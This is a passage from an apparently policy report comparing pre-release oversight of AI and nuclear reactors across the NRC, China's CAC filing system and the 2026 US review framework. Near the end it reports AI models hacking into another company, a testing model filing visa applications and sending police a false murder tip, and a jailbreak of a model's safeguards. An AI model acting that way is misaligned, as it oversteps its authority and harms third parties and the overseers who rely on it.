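Congress had already told the NRC to speed up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires it to license reactors efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act left the adequate-protection standard in place.

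Trump's order went much further. It directed the NRC to:

- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on whether an existing one may keep running within a year;
- cap the hourly fees it can collect for each review, as a way to enforce the deadlines;
- cut its workforce, and shrink the safety advisory committee to the minimum the law allows;
- reconsider its radiation limits, which assume that even a very small dose carries some risk.

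An 18-month deadline still allows the commission to refuse a licence. The fee cap puts more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's deadlines do, because the NRC would need other funding for a review that exceeded the cap. The radiation instruction affects the substance of safety rules. The order says the existing radiation model lacks a sound scientific basis, but a National Academies committee concluded in 2006 that the evidence was consistent with the model.

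The NRC had until November 23, 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). It finalized its first major change to the reactor rules under the order only on October 22. The rule lets developers support an application with test data from reactors they built for the Energy Department or the military, but they must still meet the NRC's own requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

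A second rule sets a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings previously often took years, partly because they waited for the staff's technical review. In November the commission narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

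A July proposal on radiation would do more to change what the NRC requires of plants. It would remove the requirement to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" and let companies request higher public dose limits in some circumstances. A September letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asks how the revised rules would still provide adequate protection. According to the letter, 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents are under revision.

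### How the White House took control

In February 2025 Trump required independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. If the NRC and the reviewers cannot agree, the president decides. The reviews have sometimes slowed the commission. Its members were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February, according to Camacho.

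On June 13, 2025, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had criticised cuts to the federal workforce, to say that it had terminated his position. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who favoured lighter safety rules, announced her resignation in July, citing family reasons. Two people told Camacho she had hinted that she was leaving in protest or before Trump could fire her.

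The NRC had about 2,800 full-time-equivalent staff at the start of 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, and lost more than 10 percent of them within a year. Many of those who left were experienced, and they left as the agency was expecting more applications. Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it received in May 2025 (GAO 2026). Acting on GAO's current recommendations would help the commission have enough knowledgeable staff for licensing reviews.

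The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, also gained influence over the NRC. One of its lawyers joined an NRC steering committee that recommends changes to the agency. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that the lawyer had said at a meeting that the commission would "rubber-stamp" designs approved elsewhere in government. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

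Three officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. The agency's current chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that it has lost its autonomy. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports Nieh's view that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster.

This is mainly political control. Nuclear start-ups and their investors had lobbied for faster permits and stand to gain from them, but the administration wants more nuclear power and had its own reasons to act. Calling it regulatory capture would require evidence that the lobbying caused the changes.

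### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He gave none of the reasons the law required for firing commissioners, and one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

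The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it for him. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. Chief Justice Roberts argued that presidential control lets voters know whom to blame for bad decisions, and that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

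The 1935 case shows that protecting commissioners from dismissal can also help an industry. Justice Gorsuch's concurring opinion describes William Humphrey, the commissioner in that case, as a party loyalist with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him over policy, and the Court ruled the firing unlawful. A president who cannot dismiss commissioners for their decisions may struggle to dismiss one whom an industry has captured.

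The Court left some questions open, including the status of specialised courts. It treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a possible exception because of its distinct history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision upheld the governors' protection. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case.

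*Slaughter* formally concerns only the FTC, but like the FTC, the NRC writes binding rules and decides cases. Justice Sotomayor named it in her dissent among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Within two weeks of the ruling, Trump had fired or accepted the departure of all three remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*).

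### A new AI agency after *Slaughter*

An agency that could stop a company from releasing an AI model would almost certainly exercise executive power as the Court describes it. Congress could give its members fixed terms and require a balance between the parties, but the president could probably still fire any of them at will. The NRC had both safeguards, and they protected Hanson only while a president respected them or a court would enforce them.

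Congress might be able to protect a body that tested models but could not block them from presidential control. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. An independent testing body could therefore report to Congress and publish its results, while an agency under the president decided on approval. The president could overrule the testers but would find it harder to hide their findings. No court has approved this arrangement for AI, and the power to force developers to hand over their models might count as executive power.

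Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He expects presidents to veto attempts to take that power back, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override them. Congress can still limit an AI agency's powers before creating it.

### The protections that remain

A president who replaces commissioners cannot change the law they apply, but its standard of "adequate protection" is a weak constraint. New commissioners can interpret it differently, and courts usually defer considerably to regulators on technical questions. An AI law could set a more specific standard by listing the dangers to test for and the evidence a developer must provide, which would make it easier to challenge commissioners who ignored it.

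The NRC still has to publish proposed rules, take comments and explain its final decisions. It received 136 comments on the rule about government reactor data, and in response it clarified that developers remain responsible for meeting every requirement. But the public now sees a draft only after the White House and the NRC have agreed on it. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, told Camacho that this had made the process less transparent. An AI law could require the regulator to publish its staff's original recommendation and any changes political officials requested.

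Courts can overturn a decision that breaks the law or lacks good reasons, but only if somebody is entitled to sue. A developer whose model was refused would clearly be entitled to, but people worried about an unsafe approval might not be. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025, in a case about nuclear waste storage in Texas, that only the applicant and those the NRC had admitted to its licensing proceeding could challenge the licence. Congress would have to specify who could contest the approval of an AI model.

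Voting rules offer another safeguard. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, for a decision. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would mean that every approval needed at least one minority vote. If the president fired both minority members, the remaining three could not approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The rule would stop a president from rushing an approval through, but it would also let a president keep every new model off the market by leaving seats empty.

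Funding from outside the annual budget has also given regulators limited protection. The NRC lost a tenth of its staff even though the industry was paying for most of its work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, has stronger protection on paper because it gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next payment.

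## China: official filing before public release

China's AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), lacks the protection from political control that Congress tried to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The CAC polices the Chinese internet and is also the office of a Communist Party commission. Since 2023, companies have had to file many generative AI services with it before offering them to the public. This is the closest that any system in force comes to premarket approval of generative AI, though specialists disagree about whether the filing amounts to a licence.

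### Which services have to file

China's filing rule comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

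Whether a service must file therefore depends on its audience, not its model's capability. The provider of a modest public chatbot may have to file, while a company can use a far more powerful model internally without filing. An earlier draft of the rule also covered research and internal use. *平衡与发展*, a 2023 analysis by 段, 蔡 and 金 for the law firm Han Kun, explains that the government dropped both after public comments, which greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model.

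The measures don't mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that only publishes the weights is not clearly offering a service, so it probably doesn't have to file. Someone who uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China would still be covered. The rules let officials control what the Chinese public sees, but they would do little to stop someone from using a downloaded model to plan a cyberattack. This gap matters because Chinese open models are popular. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites research by MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that put their share of worldwide downloads over one year at 17.1 percent, ahead of 15.8 percent for American models.

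### How filing works

A company applies to its local CAC office and submits a report on its security assessment. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the local office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, and the service appears on the public list only after that approval.

Products that call a filed model directly, for example through a programming interface, have a shorter route. The company registers the product with the local office, which doesn't need to send it to the central office. Both kinds of product must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

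By October 31, 2026, the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 further products, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) lists 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so the CAC added almost 500 in the next ten months. Very few of these can be frontier models.

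Beijing's government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. Filing offices elsewhere may be slower, and companies also need time to prepare their tests before they apply.

A foreign company may wait much longer. Apple released Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but did not get clearance in China until July 2026. But Apple may have spent some of that time finding partners. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Apple was expected to work with two Chinese companies, Baidu and Alibaba.

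### Launching without a filing

Officials can warn a company that breaks the measures or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Other laws may add penalties, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

App stores can also enforce such rules by keeping a service from users, even before the government has punished anyone. On July 31, 2023, a leading app store operator said it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that the operator told developers they lacked the permits required to operate in China. The interim measures would not take effect for another two weeks, and the operator cited an older rule on synthetic media.

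The CAC dealt with over 14,000 AI products that broke its rules in the first stage of a 2026 campaign, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026). That total doesn't show how many had failed to file, so it is weak evidence of how well officials enforce the filing rule.

### What the tests require

A national standards committee on cybersecurity, known as TC260, turned the measures into specific tests in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, not a compulsory one, but it is meant to support filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard is titled, lists 31 risks in five groups:

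- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy;
- two problems with accuracy and reliability in sensitive services, such as medical information.

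The developer writes three banks of test questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain any of the 31 risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
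| Does the model answer questions it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The bank must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

The standard also bars developers from using a training data source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. In automated checks of a larger sample, at least 98 percent must be acceptable.

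### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Human reviewers find none of the listed risks in 940 of 1,000 sampled answers, and an automated classifier detects none in 925. The chatbot passes this first test because both results are above 90 percent. It fails the second because it refuses only 279 (93 percent) of the 300 questions it should refuse, and it needs to refuse 285.

The company retrains the chatbot to be more cautious. The new version refuses 291 of the questions it should refuse, but also 21 of the 300 it should answer. The limit is 15, so the chatbot fails again. A third version refuses 288 of the questions it should refuse and 12 of those it should answer, and passes if it still does well enough on the first test.

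The pass marks have a serious weakness because they apply to all the risks together. The first bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of them. The second bank needs only 20 out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A chatbot could get all of these wrong and still pass both tests if it did well on everything else. Such failures may be tolerable if the answers are mildly offensive, but not if they include a working recipe for a biological weapon. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risks would need a separate pass mark for each risk.

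### Political content and severe risks

The tests mostly measure whether a model produces forbidden or harmful content. The standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern that AI tools could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable, according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

More severe dangers receive less attention. The 2024 document told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But neither its list of 31 risks nor the 2025 list has a category for these dangers.

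A question about nerve gas could still count under terrorism or illegal content. But testing whether a model refuses such a question doesn't measure how much it could help a determined attacker who gets past the refusals. The 2025 standard also requires developers to check their own systems for backdoors and security flaws, which protects the model from attackers but doesn't measure how much help it could give them.

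### Who runs the tests

Developers write the test questions, test their own models and report the results. This gives them even more control than Boeing had over the certification of the 737 MAX, because the FAA approved the methods Boeing used to show compliance. A developer could make the test easy to pass by choosing questions its model already handled well.

The interim measures require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to officials during an inspection and to provide technical help. Outside evaluators can also use the national standard. But the measures don't require anyone to repeat a developer's tests, and repeat testing was an important part of the reform in Gujarat. CSET says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

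The developer must also organise another internal safety assessment after an important update, but the rule leaves the developer to judge which updates are important.

### Independence from the state and from companies

The filing decision is not independent of the state, and the test criteria make political control part of the regulator's job. A company whose chatbot criticises the Communist Party risks failing for that reason alone. Castro compared approving AI models to approving publications when discussing American proposals, and the comparison fits the Chinese system well. A law that limited approval to a few physical and cyber dangers would give officials less power over speech.

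Companies also have influence. They made up more than half of the 41 organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among them and so helped design a test for their own products. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank's study of how China makes its AI rules, lists policy researchers at technology companies among the people who shaped the rules, along with mid-level officials, academics and journalists.

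None of this proves capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The exemption for internal use saved companies money, but the government also wants a strong AI industry and says so in the measures. The drafters may simply have been the people who understood the technology best.

Local governments are another possible source of leniency. Beijing's municipal officials help companies through the process and advertise the number of models filed, so they have a reason to want local applications to succeed. The central CAC makes the final decision, which limits the harm this can do.

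Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the CAC favours some companies, because it announces the services it accepts but not how many it turns down. If it published its refusals, with reasons, they could compare how it treats large and small companies, or Chinese and foreign ones. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025) also criticises the lack of a system for disclosing information about algorithm filings.

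### Is a filing a licence?

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, contrasts two specialists' views. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have seen many AI companies just register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that in practice regulators began to treat registration "more like a licensing regime".

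The text of Chinese law supports Zhang. The interim measures use the term "filing" and deal with permits in a separate article, which requires a permit only where another law does. In principle, a filing gives officials information and does not forbid anything. 王 (2023) defends this view of administrative filing in general in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, but lists filings that work as licences among the abuses that occur in practice. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on generative AI filings, argues that the authority's duty should be to receive documents and check that the procedure has been followed.

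Sheehan's description fits the main route better. A developer has to run set tests and wait for the central CAC to accept the filing, and officials can suspend a service that launches without that acceptance. This combination of required testing and a veto is what Carpenter and Ezell mean by approval regulation. People also call it approval, as in the state-owned China Daily's headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Zhang's description is closer to the local registration of products built on models that have already passed.

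The legal label still matters to a company whose filing is held up. The interim measures don't list the grounds on which officials may refuse a filing, so the company may struggle to show that the officials made a mistake. Londoño raised a similar concern about informal vetting in the United States.

### Plans for an AI law

China still had no national law specifically on AI in early November 2026, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one. It also plans safety standards covering AI systems from development to use.

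凤凰网 reports that the plans would require developers and operators to manage risks more closely and disclose dangers, incidents and security flaws. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for trying out new products under lighter rules. The site links the plans to incidents in which American models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Depending on what they require, life-cycle standards could apply to models before their public release, including those that companies use only internally.

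Some Chinese scholars want an explicit licence for high-risk AI activities. A model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require one, create a dedicated AI regulator, and set separate duties for foundation models, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A rival draft by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law would regulate AI according to its risks and set out fuller rules on liability, but neither draft has legal force.

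## The United States in 2026: pre-release review without a licensing law

No American law requires AI developers to get government permission before releasing a model. Yet in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI held back the full launch of one of its own at the administration's request. Officials also wrote a framework for reviewing future models but decided not to publish it. Much of what outsiders know about the review comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

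### The shift towards testing

The administration at first had little interest in safety testing. In June 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created under President Biden, as CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

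Anthropic changed the debate in April 2026 when it announced Mythos and said the model was too dangerous to release broadly. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what a model is capable of. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements gave CAISI early access but no veto, and NIST expected the results to encourage "voluntary product improvements".

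Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were also discussing an executive order on evaluating frontier models before release. Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval around the same time.

### Executive order 14409

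Trump nearly signed an order in May but withdrew it after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, an analysis by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Jenner & Block. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions concerns that the draft could make American AI less competitive.

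The president signed a revised version, executive order 14409, on June 2. Its opening rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*).

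The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, points out. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. News reports usually describe the 30 days as the month before public release, but the public may have to wait longer.

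The classified test covers only cyberattacks, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. However, CAISI's voluntary tests also cover biological and chemical risks.

The order says that this part does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

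### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, Lutnick's department sent Anthropic a letter that used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities. The ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

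The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence of it. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

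This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government has not published evidence that would let anyone check it. A narrow jailbreak can still matter if it exposes a serious ability. But if Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. By then Anthropic had negotiated privately with the White House. Londoño notes that Fable came back with tighter guardrails and now passes more requests to weaker models. He adds that nobody outside the talks knows what had made it too dangerous or, later, safe enough to return.

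### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards a general release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, quotes both statements. It also cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The launch followed on July 9, after a 13-day limited preview.

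Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model it announced on July 21. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) mentions no delay in that case.

### How the review works

The order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed framework, and the White House said in early August that they had met the deadline. On August 4 it went over the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not release it to anyone else. According to The Next Web, a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

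Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest description, relying on anonymous sources briefed on the August meetings. The table separates their claims from what official documents and named sources have disclosed.

| Question | What outsiders know | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". | Anonymous sources |
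| Who decides whether a model is covered? | The director of the NSA, using a classified test and threshold. | Lawyers' summaries of the order |
| Who tests the models? | CAISI leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. | NIST |
| Who takes part in the 30-day review? | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge. | Anonymous sources |
| What does the government log? | Who has access to each model, which it must keep in a high-security environment. | Anonymous sources |
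| What is exempt? | Open models. Many less advanced closed models will probably fall outside the framework too. | Anonymous sources |
| Can a developer appeal? | Officials have not published any appeal procedure. | None |

The exemption for open models, if the sources are right, is hard to justify on safety grounds. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as it did with Fable, but it can't recall an open one. An early review would therefore be most useful for open models. The best open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, which reduces the immediate danger, but the framework already has a capability threshold to account for that.

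Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This helps avoid the problem with Boeing's MCAS, which Boeing changed after analysing its safety. The drawback is that a developer weeks from launch has little time to fix a serious flaw.

Officials have a reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But they could still publish the procedure, including who makes the decision and on what grounds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public can't judge whether the tests are any good or see which organisations are shaping the framework. China's regulator does not announce its refusals, but the standard that Chinese chatbots have to meet is public.

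### Is the review a licence in all but name?

Critics on the left and right say the framework amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress describes it as "voluntary" in name only, and Londoño, a libertarian, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The administration responds that its order rules out mandatory licensing. Calling the review voluntary was reasonable in early June. Cooper and colleagues wrote on June 8 that companies could choose "when and how to engage" with it, but four days later the government took Fable off the market.

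Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, compulsory testing plus a veto based on the results, offers a way to test the claim.

The administration has something like the power to refuse approval. It used export controls to recall a product already on sale, which resembles an emergency stop order. But a stop order normally requires officials to prove the danger, and Anthropic instead had to satisfy the government before it could bring Fable back. OpenAI could in theory have ignored the request to limit GPT-5.6, but the request came soon after Anthropic had lost its two best models, and Altman's message shows that OpenAI did not want the delay.

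There is less evidence that testing is compulsory. Londoño argues that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but Fable is a poor example. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total to probe Fable's safeguards before launch. If so, the government was not punishing a refusal to cooperate, and cooperation may offer other developers little protection. A drug company with FDA approval can sell its drug until the agency follows a set procedure to withdraw it, while Anthropic lost Fable within hours of receiving a letter.

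It is also unclear whether test results decided either case. The Fable controls apparently began with a tip about a jailbreak, and officials have not said what they learned from GPT-5.6.

The administration therefore seems to have a veto it can use at will, without the fixed tests and published standard of a licensing system. The practical difference may be small for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is larger for the public, because a law could require officials to give reasons and let courts review them. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Bills in Congress would create such a process, and a rival plan would set up an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

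### The September accord and mandatory reporting

By late summer, the administration had a different problem, after OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents of its own.

On September 29 Trump met AI executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, prevent them from hacking other systems, accept outside audits and have a board committee review progress.

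The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Outside audits could help expose such failures. But if the companies choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that made Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable.

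Officials took a firmer line within two weeks. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, 19 of them in August. The department had not processed any of them. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up to oversee AI, announced that all AI companies must disclose such incidents at once and repair the damage. They told Curi, Caputo and Fried that this was "not optional" (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

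The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies but doesn't cite a law or name a penalty. A company that stayed silent would have to guess what might happen to it, much as a developer that refused the 30-day review would.

The visa applications also show a gap in the review. A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, and officials who see the model only in the last month before release may be too late to prevent it.

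### Signs of company influence

The clearest sign of industry influence is the length of the review. The withdrawn draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR reports that some industry officials, whom it does not name, pushed for 14 days. The final order allows 30.

The shorter 30-day limit doesn't prove regulatory capture. Cooper and colleagues attribute the change to concerns inside the White House as well as in industry, and nobody has shown that 30 days is too short. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its limited launch. The evidence for capture would be stronger if testers said they needed more time and officials overruled them to please the companies.

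OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also helped to shape the unpublished framework by commenting on a draft, and the White House said that it was consulting "many more" businesses. Firms outside the meetings had no such opportunity, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. A small lab may escape the review for now, but it can't tell how capable its next model would have to be for the rules to apply.

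Nvidia had an interest in the exemption for open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models and met both Trump and Lutnick in the week before the framework meetings. Anonymous sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* said that Nvidia staff then took part in those meetings and that open models came up. The timing suggests Nvidia may have influenced the exemption, but officials may already have wanted it, perhaps to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

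Amazon helped bring about the action against Anthropic. It raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon develops its own models but has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so its motive is hard to guess. Regulators often learn about dangers from competitors and customers, and they need a way to check such reports before acting on them. Londoño points out that the public learned the source of this complaint only through the press.

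Carpenter and Moss's test is whether industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Outsiders can't apply it here because they have neither the companies' comments nor the drafts written before and after those comments. Publishing both would take the government little effort and would not reveal any classified test.

### Signs of political control

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it restricted Fable. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work.

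The courts have disagreed about these measures. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Officials had also attacked Anthropic in public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused it of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary who had also publicly criticized the company, later became a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which now tells Anthropic how to handle its incidents. An agency with recusal rules would have to consider whether he should take part in decisions about the company.

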